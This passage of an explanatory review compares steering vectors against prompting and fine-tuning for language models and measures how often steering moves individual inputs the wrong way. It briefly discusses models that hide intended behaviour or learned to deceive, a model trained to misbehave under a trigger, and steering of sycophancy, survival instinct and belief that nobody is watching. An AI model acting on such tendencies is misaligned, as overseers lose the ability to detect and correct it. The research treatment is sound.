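OSGA nearly halved both hallucination rates and lost far fewer real objects than fine-tuning did. For every 100 real objects in the pictures, steering made the model omit about four more and invent about seven fewer. Shi and colleagues report that the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 73.0 to 79.5. These figures match an F1 calculated with precision defined as 100% minus the average of the two hallucination rates. If precision is instead defined in the usual way, as the share of mentioned objects that are real, F1 rises only from 83.4 to 84.1.

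The vector also raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, from 79.8% to 86.3% on one set of pictures and by 6.0 and 3.2 points on two others. A second vector, fitted to a different example, raised accuracy at recognising abusive memes from 46.3% to 55.7% but barely changed it for sarcasm.

To test their selection rule, Shi and colleagues fitted vectors to ten randomly chosen examples. On average, these vectors reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object to 24.6%, slightly lower than the 25.8% for the selected example in the same test. But the model then mentioned only 67.4% of the real objects, compared with 77.6% for the selected example. Almost any example seems to reduce invented objects, and a well-chosen one makes the model less likely to leave out real ones.

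Low steering strengths reduced hallucination at every layer, while strengths above 1 reduced it in the first five layers but increased it in layers 10 to 22. The main comparisons don't include a random vector or a prompt telling the model to mention only what it can see, so they don't show whether a simple instruction would have worked as well.

### Combining ready-made vectors

Another way to avoid overfitting is to train fewer numbers. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Adapt*, start with five ready-made vectors and fit only the amount of each:

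v = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + a₄v₄ + a₅v₅

For reasoning tasks, the five vectors represent the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and conscientiousness. For safety tasks, they represent fairness, sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and lawfulness. Han and colleagues build each vector from contrasting prompts that don't mention the task.

They then choose the five amounts using twelve labelled examples, balanced between questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong. A combination of amounts earns points for making the correct answer more likely on the questions the model gets wrong. It loses 20 points for each correct answer it turns into a wrong one, and 10 points if it makes the model noticeably less confident in a correct answer. A typical correction earns only one to three points, so the search strongly favours edits that do no damage. Bayesian optimisation, which uses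 the scores so far to decide which combination to try next, tests 400 combinations on the twelve examples.

The table averages the published scores over nine tasks, five in reasoning and four in safety.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 66.9 | 72.7 | 56.2 |
| Prompt with one example | 63.5 | 72.3 | 46.9 |
| Prompt with two examples | 60.9 | 73.4 | 44.6 |
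| Prompt with instructions | 65.9 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| Difference-in-means | 65.4 | 69.9 | 58.1 |
| Best single ready-made vector | 68.2 | 72.8 | 60.4 |
| Steer2Adapt | 72.4 | 75.3 | 62.0 |

Steer2Adapt improved on the unsteered model in all 27 combinations of task and model and had the highest score in 18. Difference-in-means made two of the three models worse on average. The 8.2% improvement that Han and colleagues report is relative to the unsteered scores and equals an average gain of 4.6 percentage points. Almost a quarter of the total gain comes from Mistral's rise from 49.7 to 79.2 on one safety task.

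The comparison with few-shot prompting is not entirely fair, because the prompts contained one or two examples while steering used all twelve. Mistral also handled the prompts poorly. Given two examples, it scored between 49.5 and 49.7 on all five reasoning tasks, with almost no variation between runs, probably because it gave the same answer every time. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how much a model that handles prompt examples properly can learn from them.

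Collecting twelve balanced examples, six correct and six incorrect, can also require more than twelve labels. If a model is right 87% of the time, finding six mistakes means labelling about 45 questions on average.

To test whether the choice of ready-made vectors matters, Han and colleagues used the safety vectors on Llama's reasoning tasks. The average was 62.7, compared with 61.9 without steering and 66.9 with the reasoning vectors. The gain therefore seems to depend on having relevant vectors. However, the code and logic entries in this test are identical, including their standard deviations, so one may be a copying error. Steering also reduced accuracy on grammar tests by about 2.4% on average.

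### Cleaning a vector from fifty pairs

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, try to remove noise from the difference-in-means vector. They fit the vector to 50 contrast pairs and use a sparse autoencoder to find the features that are more active in the positive examples. GPT-4o-mini then judges from a short description of each feature whether it relates to the target behaviour. Wang and colleagues subtract the unrelated features from the vector and add other autoencoder features whose descriptions resemble those of the relevant features.

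They tested the result on Llama 3 8B with 50 open-ended questions for each behaviour. The table gives success rates.

| Behaviour | Unsteered | LoRA fine-tuning | Difference-in-means | Refined vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2% | 10% | 20% | 34% |
| Accepting correction | 88% | 94% | 86% | 98% |
| Hallucination | 2% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 24% | 38% | 34% | 44% |
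| Survival instinct | 72% | 80% | 78% | 88% |
| Average | 37.6% | 46.4% | 45.6% | 56.4% |

The refined vector's average lead over plain difference-in-means is about three standard errors, but most of the gaps on single behaviours are too small to interpret. Wang and colleagues tuned four settings separately for each behaviour. If they tuned on the test questions, part of the lead comes from that tuning.

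Besides the 50 pairs, the refinement needs an autoencoder with 65,000 features, a description of each feature and a second language model to read the descriptions. With these, it can add features that never appeared in the examples. The results don't show that it beats prompting, because the only prompt Wang and colleagues tried was "You are a helpful assistant."

### SteerScope: steering against prompting and fine-tuning

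*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison. Its test suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Each method has to make the model work a given concept into its answers. The suite includes 500 concepts, each with 72 contrast pairs written by another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Full fine-tuning took too much compute to run on more than 20 concepts.

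GPT-4o-mini scores each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept. Yang and colleagues compare these scores with the average damage on eleven other measures, including fluency, relevance to the question, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and susceptibility to jailbreaks. They repeat the test at many steering strengths so that no method's result depends on a single favorable setting.

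On both models, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more damage. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the prompt for the concept. The best steering method, A-PSR, learns an edit at every layer to imitate the effect of such a prompt. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, while the eleven measures fell by an average of 11% and 12% of their range, respectively.

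The result doesn't depend much on how one weighs the side effects. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and in more than 99.8% of them no other method beat prompting. When they concentrated the weight on a few measures, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

Some steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did, so this result does not show that prompting beats every steering method. A user who cares most about expressing the concept might accept the damage. Prompts can also make this tradeoff. On ordinary English questions, a blunt instruction to mention the concept even if it makes no sense raised the larger model's concept score by 1.45 points, compared with 1.41 for A-PSR and 1.08 for the more careful prompt, but it also damaged relevance the most of the three.

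The choice of tests may also favour prompting. Five of the eleven side-effect measures compare the probabilities of fixed answers, and an instruction to mention a concept has little influence on whether the model picks A or B. A constant steering vector still acts on those questions. This is a real disadvantage, but it would matter less to someone who only wanted to change open-ended writing.

### What happens with 24 rows

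Each concept's 72 pairs make 144 labelled rows, half of them positive. Yang and colleagues also fitted every method to smaller sets. They scored the results by the harmonic mean of concept expression, relevance and fluency. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give a combined score of 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three makes the combined score 0.

The table shows the gain in this score over the unsteered model. The figures for 24 rows are averages over five random draws. Those for 144 rows come from a separate test with different questions.

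| Method | 2B, 24 rows | 2B, 144 rows | 9B, 24 rows | 9B, 144 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Blunt instruction | 0.62 | 0.60 | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| A-PSR (imitates a prompt, all layers) | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| S-PSR (the same, one layer) | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT (trained edit at four layers) | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
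| HyperSteer (network that generates vectors) | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| RePS (trained on preferences) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| FLAS (network that moves activations in steps) | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
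| Difference-in-means, shuffled labels | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The two prompts use no training rows, so their scores should be the same in both tests. Their scores differ by less than 0.08 between the tests, which suggests that the tests are similar enough for a rough comparison. With 24 rows, the eleven methods missing from the table gained less than 0.15 on both models.

A-PSR beat the prompt on the combined score when it had all 144 rows, but that score leaves out most of the side effects. With 24 rows, A-PSR and every other method scored below the prompt on both models. Having fewer rows hurt fine-tuning at least as much as A-PSR, with LoRA losing half of its gain on the smaller model and almost all of it on the larger one.

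Yang and colleagues also tested sets of 6, 12, 36 and 72 rows. They report that on the larger model, HyperSteer and difference-in-means kept a relatively large part of their full effect with only a few examples, while A-PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more. The full effect of difference-in-means is small, though, so it still isn't a good choice for small data. HyperSteer trains one network on all the concepts together, so even with a few rows per concept it learns from many rows in total.

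The small-data results may somewhat understate how well the methods work. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using all 144 rows and kept it for the smaller sets, but Bas and Novak found that vectors from few examples work best at low strengths. Smaller sets can also mean less training. LoRA processes 36 positive examples per update, so each pass through the data gives two updates with 72 positive examples and one with 12. If the number of passes stayed at 24, LoRA got half as many updates with 12 as with 72.

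A method's gain can also depend on which examples are collected. Across the five draws of 24 rows on the smaller model, A-PSR's gain for a given concept had a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with an average gain of 0.63. Full fine-tuning varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.16 and an average gain of 0.37. Difference-in-means had a standard deviation of only 0.04, but this was larger than its average gain of 0.03, and shuffling the labels gave nearly the same spread. Both prompts had a standard deviation of zero because they use no rows and the test removed randomness from the model's answers.

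Steering was also less reliable when the questions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. On the smaller model, the concept usually appeared about as strongly as in English, but relevance fell more under 11 of the 13 methods that had a clear effect. Prompting kept all of its combined gain in these languages, A-PSR kept 92% and difference-in-means kept 46%. The losses were mostly smaller on the larger model, where difference-in-means kept 88%.

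### Larger models

The language models in these comparisons date from 2023 and 2024 and have 2 to 9 billion parameters. The results are good evidence of how the methods rank on such models but a poor guide to effect sizes on much larger ones.

Even the step from 2 to 9 billion parameters is hard to interpret. With all the data, both prompting and most steering methods improved, so neither gained a clear advantage. Most methods in SteerScope edit layer 20, about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but halfway through the larger one. A change in the results could therefore come from the edit's position as much as from the model's size.

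Prompting may remain hard to beat, because larger models tend to follow instructions better. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* mentions a report by Alex Turner's group at Google DeepMind, which trained steering vectors for Gemini 1.5 and found that they no longer beat prompting on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

The post argues that this matters little for safety, because the important cases are those where a model ignores its instructions or hides what it would do. SteerScope doesn't test such cases. Its concepts are easy to put into words, and the models have no reason to resist them. The Poser result is closer to such a case, but Poser's developers deliberately trained that model to misbehave under a known condition. These experiments don't test whether a vector fitted to one example would also work on a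 large model that had learned to deceive by itself.

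## How often steering moves an individual input the wrong way

In language models, researchers can count how many inputs a steering vector moves the wrong way, even when it raises the average score.

### Measuring the effect on one input

Suppose a question offers two answers, and only one of them matches the target behaviour. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities in the same way as the two-number policy in the first section. Its preference for the target answer is

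m = logit(target answer) − logit(other answer)

If the model has to choose between these two answers, it picks the target with probability 50% at m = 0 and 73% at m = 1.

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) computed m for each input at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of this line is the input's steerability, and an input with a negative slope is anti-steerable. Braun and colleagues instead measured the change in m between strength 0 and strength 1, and called an input anti-steerable if m fell.

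The two measures can give different results. Suppose m falls by 3 at strength −1 and by 0.5 at strength 1. A line through these points and the unsteered value has a slope of 1.25, so the input counts as steerable, even though adding the vector makes the target answer less likely. Similarly, the cheese vector in the maze network worked only when subtracted.

Both measures also count reversals that hardly matter, so the share of reversed inputs is not the share of answers that steering switches away from the target. If m falls from −5 to −5.5, the probability of the target answer only drops from 0.7% to 0.4%. A smaller fall, from 0.2 to −0.2, changes which answer is more likely.

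An average says little about how many inputs reverse. If the shifts in m are normally distributed, the share of inputs that move the wrong way is

Φ(−mean / standard deviation)

where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below x. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, this is Φ(−0.5), or about 31%. The reversed inputs lose 1.3 on average. Yet the average gain would look very secure, because over 500 test questions it would have a standard error of only 0.09. A stronger edit wouldn't help if every shift grew in proportion, since the mean and the standard deviation would grow together.

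The shape of the distribution matters too. If half of the inputs gain 3 and the other half lose 1, the mean is again 1 and the standard deviation is again 2, but half of the inputs move the wrong way.

### Reversals across forty behaviours

Tan and colleagues were the first to analyse this variation input by input. They fitted difference-in-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a personality trait, a belief or a potentially dangerous tendency. Their two main models were Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen 1.5-14B-Chat.

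Steerability varied widely across inputs within every behaviour. For behaviours that were easy to steer, most inputs clustered around a clearly positive value. For harder ones, the inputs often split into two clusters, sometimes with one of them negative. On many of these behaviours, steering moved almost half of the inputs the wrong way.

A shortage of examples doesn't explain this, because each set typically supplied about 400 training pairs, and about 150 are enough to determine the direction for most behaviours. The choice of layer doesn't explain it either. For the behaviours with the worst results, Tan and colleagues searched all the layers again and found the same best layer in almost every case.

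The answer format explains part of it. In some sets the answers are "Yes" and "No", while in others they are statements labelled "A" and "B". Tan and colleagues found that vectors often worked better when the target answer was one particular word or letter. Suppose a vector raises m by 1 because of the behaviour, but also shifts the model towards "Yes" over "No" by 2 on every question. Then m rises by 3 when the target answer is "Yes" and falls by 1 when it is "No", which produces the two clusters in the example above.

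Models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No", but whether "A" or "B" was easier depended on the behaviour. These biases accounted for a large part of the variance in steerability for some behaviours, but left most of it unexplained for others.

The bias is hard to remove. Tan and colleagues had already balanced the training questions so that each word or letter was the target equally often. This should cancel the difference between "Yes" and "No" in the vector, but the vector may still affect later layers differently depending on the form of the answer. Correcting the model's general preference for "Yes" wouldn't help either, because the correction would change m by the same amount with and without steering.

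Behaviours that were hard to steer in Llama were usually hard to steer in Qwen too (rank correlation 0.77). Tan and colleagues found similar agreement when they added Gemma 2 2B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. They conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset rather than the model. But this agreement is about which behaviours are easiest to steer, so it doesn't show whether the larger model had fewer reversals.

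### Steering under changed prompts

Someone who steers a chatbot can't control everything users write to it. Tan and colleagues therefore tested their vectors after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. For example, when the target was the belief that nobody is watching the model, they told the model either that humans were watching it or that no humans were. In some tests, the system prompt, which sets the chatbot's general behaviour, contradicted the user's message.

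Vectors that worked well under the original prompts usually worked well under the changed ones. Across behaviours, the rank correlation between steerability under the two sets of prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Rank correlation compares only the order of the behaviours, so it would still be 1 if every vector lost half of its effect. Average steerability fell under the changed prompts, especially in Qwen, and a few behaviours fell far below the rest.

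Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. The correlation between the difference in behaviour and the share of the effect that remained after transfer was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. Tan and colleagues consider this a problem because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

### Seven kinds of training prompt

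If weak training prompts caused the reversals, better prompts should make them rarer. Braun and colleagues tested this in Llama 2-7B-Chat with the seven prompt types described earlier, which are different combinations of a recorded answer, an instruction and five worked examples. They fitted each vector to 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. The ranges below are across all seven prompt types.

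| Behaviours | Average change in m | Share of inputs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Six easiest to steer | 2.12 to 3.15 | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| All 36 | Positive for every kind of prompt | 29% to 43% |
| Six hardest to steer | Negative for some kinds of prompt | About half |

Although the average effects were positive, every kind of prompt moved at least 29% of the inputs the wrong way. The share for individual behaviours ranged from 3% to 50%. Even for the six easiest behaviours, the best kind of prompt moved roughly one input in ten the wrong way.

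Mostly the same behaviours were hard to steer whichever kind of prompt was used to train the vectors, and for many pairs of kinds the correlation across behaviours exceeded 0.8. The results for individual inputs were much less consistent, and Braun found that vectors trained with five worked examples alone correlated negatively with many of the others. An input that one vector moves the wrong way may therefore move the right way with another vector for the same behaviour.

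This suggests averaging vectors as a remedy, which Braun did not test. If two vectors each produce shifts with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the shifts are unrelated, the average of the two shifts has a standard deviation of 1.4, and the share of reversed inputs would fall from 31% to 24%. Averaging the vectors themselves would achieve this only if their effects add up in the later layers.

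### Agreement and separation

Braun and colleagues looked for properties of the training activations that would reveal in advance which behaviours are hard to steer. They found two.

One is the agreement among the training pairs. Let Δᵢ be the activation of the positive example in pair i minus that of the negative one, and let v be the average of these differences over n pairs, which is the steering vector. Then

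agreement = (1/n) × Σ cos(Δᵢ, v)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The agreement is 1 if all the differences point the same way. If they have similar lengths, it is about the length of v divided by the length of a typical single-pair difference, the inverse of a ratio that Braun measured. That makes it about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and less than 0.25 for the hardest.

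The other property is the separation between positive and negative activations along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues projected every activation onto the line through the two group means and calculated

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the positive and negative projections and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the means are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1. With normal distributions, a cut halfway between the means would then put 31% of the activations on the wrong side, compared with 2% at a d′ of 4.

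Behaviours with higher agreement or greater separation had larger average shifts and fewer reversals. Both relations are statistically significant across the 36 behaviours, and Braun describes the link as strong. Significance alone doesn't show that the link is strong, because with 36 behaviours a rank correlation of about 0.33 is enough to be significant.

Agreement is harder to interpret with few examples, because each difference is included in the average it is compared with. If the differences were unrelated, the agreement would be about 1/√n, which is 0.06 for 250 pairs but 0.32 for ten. Ten pairs of noise would therefore show higher agreement than hundreds of pairs for one of Braun's hardest behaviours. Comparing the differences with each other avoids this problem, because the average cosine between unrelated differences is about zero.

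High agreement also doesn't guarantee reliable steering. Adding an instruction to the prompts made the differences line up much better, but the resulting vectors still reversed about as many inputs. The predictors compare behaviours that share one prompt format, and raising agreement by changing the format doesn't seem to make steering more reliable. Braun notes that his results are correlations and that a third factor, such as how coherently the model represents the behaviour, could explain both the geometry and the steering.

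Bas and Novak found a near-zero correlation between steering success and the gap between positive and negative examples. This doesn't directly contradict Braun's result, because Bas and Novak did not divide the gap by the spread within each group. In the example above, the gap is 2 in both cases, but d′ is 4 in one and 1 in the other. Bas and Novak also scored free-form text, while Braun scored multiple-choice answers.

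Two newer papers examine separation in other models. *Genesis Steering* (2026) selects 128 positive and 128 negative examples using scores meant to show whether an example came from a model's own training data. In Llama 3.1 8B, this selection reduced the separation between the groups, and the resulting vectors steered worse than those from random subsets of the same size. This is slightly stronger evidence than a correlation across behaviours, because the behaviour stayed the same, but the selection may also have changed other properties of the examples. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) compares d′ with steering accuracy at each layer of Gemma 2 9B, aiming to reduce the number of settings to test.

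### The limits of a single direction

Braun argues that applying the same shift to every input is too simple for many behaviours. It can work well only if the differences between positive and negative activations point in similar directions and have similar lengths. In his data, the lengths varied little relative to their average, and about equally for easy and hard behaviours, so only the directions distinguished the two. He concludes that reversals come mainly from pushing in the wrong direction for some inputs, and that choosing a better strength wouldn't solve the problem.

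The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Low agreement between pairs can mean that a behaviour has several directions or that the pairs differ in wording or topic. Differences in wording or topic would average out over hundreds of pairs, and the remaining direction could still be correct. The reversals show that later layers process inputs differently, but they do not show whether the model represents the behaviour in several ways or the questions in one set measure several behaviours.

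Another of Braun's tests can't support his view. He trained two kinds of linear classifier to tell positive activations from negative ones, and both separated the two groups almost completely, even for behaviours where the groups overlapped along the steering vector. This doesn't show that the activations contain information the vector misses, because he tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations he trained them on, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can normally separate any two groups, even with random labels.

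If a constant shift is too simple, the natural remedy is an edit that depends on the input, such as multiplying the activation by a matrix. Braun points out that a more flexible edit can overfit the training examples and fail on new inputs. This risk is serious with only a handful of examples, because a full matrix for his model would have almost 17 million entries.

### Newer models and fixed settings

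Most of this evidence comes from one model released in 2023. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested difference-in-means vectors for seven behaviours on Llama 2 7B and three newer models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B). Raj chose the layer and strength on one set of questions, then kept them fixed. Raj only allowed strengths that kept the estimated loss on three general benchmarks within a set limit.

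The average gains were stable, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the questions used for selection and new ones, but the side effects were less predictable. With a limit of 1 percentage point on side effects, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both raised the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions, compared with 72.7% at a limit of 3 points. A setting counted as raising the behaviour if its average gain was reliably above zero, which a vector can easily achieve while moving a third of inputs the wrong way. The vectors also came from 204 to 900 pairs, far more than a few demonstrations.

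Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, likewise chose one strength for each method and kept it for all later tests. They compared four methods on six models and tested whether each method controlled the behaviour, preserved general abilities and kept working under altered prompts. The table shows how often four of the models chose the target answer on questions about hallucination.

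| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58% | 58% | 52% | 72% |
| Difference-in-means | 84% | 58% | 56% | 88% |
| Inference-time intervention | 88% | 70% | 52% | 78% |
| Main direction of variation (PCA) | 28% | 50% | 50% | 72% |
| PCA of embeddings | 28% | 52% | 54% | 74% |

On the smaller Llama model, both PCA methods lowered the score by 30 points, so they must have changed at least 30% of the answers from right to wrong. PCA doesn't determine which end of the line it finds corresponds to the behaviour, so the vectors may have had the wrong sign. The small differences in score mean little, because all the scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 questions per test and a standard error of up to 7 points.

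Changing the prompts weakened some of the gains from steering. On the smaller Llama model, difference-in-means had raised the average probability of the target answer from 0.59 to 0.78, and adding a role to the prompt reduced it to 0.67. On Qwen2.5, where steering had achieved less, the role prompt made almost no difference. Ding and colleagues conclude that good results on clean prompts overstate how reliable steering is in practice. However, their criteria use averages and variances, so they don't show whether steering moves fewer inputs the wrong way on the newer models.

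*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the logits of about a quarter of individual prompts hardly move at ordinary steering strengths. It calls these prompts "anti-steerable", but does not use the term for prompts that move the wrong way, so this figure is not an improvement on the third that Braun and colleagues measured. Raising the strength to 8 shifted almost all of these prompts, but often made the text incoherent or took it off topic.

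The same work lists the best "direction accuracy" that any available vector achieved on each of seven behaviours, ranging from 65.7% to 77.1%. If this is the share of prompts that moved the intended way, as the name suggests, 23% to 34% of prompts didn't, even with the best vector. For six of the seven behaviours, the best vector came from a different behaviour, so a vector can score well in these tests without representing the behaviour it is supposed to control.

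### Free-form text

Reversals are harder to count when the model writes its own answer. As with robots, the result can differ between attempts at the same input, and the model that scores the answers adds errors. If steering improved every answer by 1 point, but the difference between one steered and one unsteered score had random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 31% of the inputs would appear to have moved the wrong way. A fair count would need several answers per prompt with and without steering.

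Most studies of free-form text therefore report averages, which are not encouraging. In tests of sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, Raj found that the effects measured on multiple-choice questions carried over unevenly to free-form answers. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that some traits barely appear in the steered text, and that a vector's effect on a new task depends on how naturally the trait fits that task.

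Weak average effects also make frequent reversals more likely. In SteerScope, difference-in-means vectors from 24 rows had almost no average effect on the smaller model. If the shifts are spread evenly around an average near zero, about half of the inputs move the wrong way. None of these studies counted reversals for vectors from so few examples, but such vectors are noisier than those from hundreds of pairs, and the extra noise gives no reason to expect fewer reversals.

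### Adapting the edit to the input

Since one vector acts differently on different inputs, another approach is to adapt the edit to each input. *Where to Steer* (2026) still steers with a vector but chooses the layer for each input. It reports the share of steerable inputs as well as the average effect, and finds that this works better than using one fixed layer. The advantage also held for free-form answers on a truthfulness dataset and a safety dataset, without a meaningful loss of fluency or coherence.

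This is the most direct evidence that reversals can be reduced. But the comparison is between steering methods, so it doesn't show whether newer models have fewer reversals than Llama 2 when steered with the same fixed vector. The other 2026 studies don't settle that question either.

Choosing a layer also can't help with an input that moves the wrong way at every layer. It would be better not to steer such inputs at all. SteerAct does this for robots, with gates that can turn the edit off. A gate for a language model would have to predict from the prompt alone whether the edit will help. The training pairs may not contain enough information for that, since Braun's vectors for the same behaviour often moved different inputs the wrong way.
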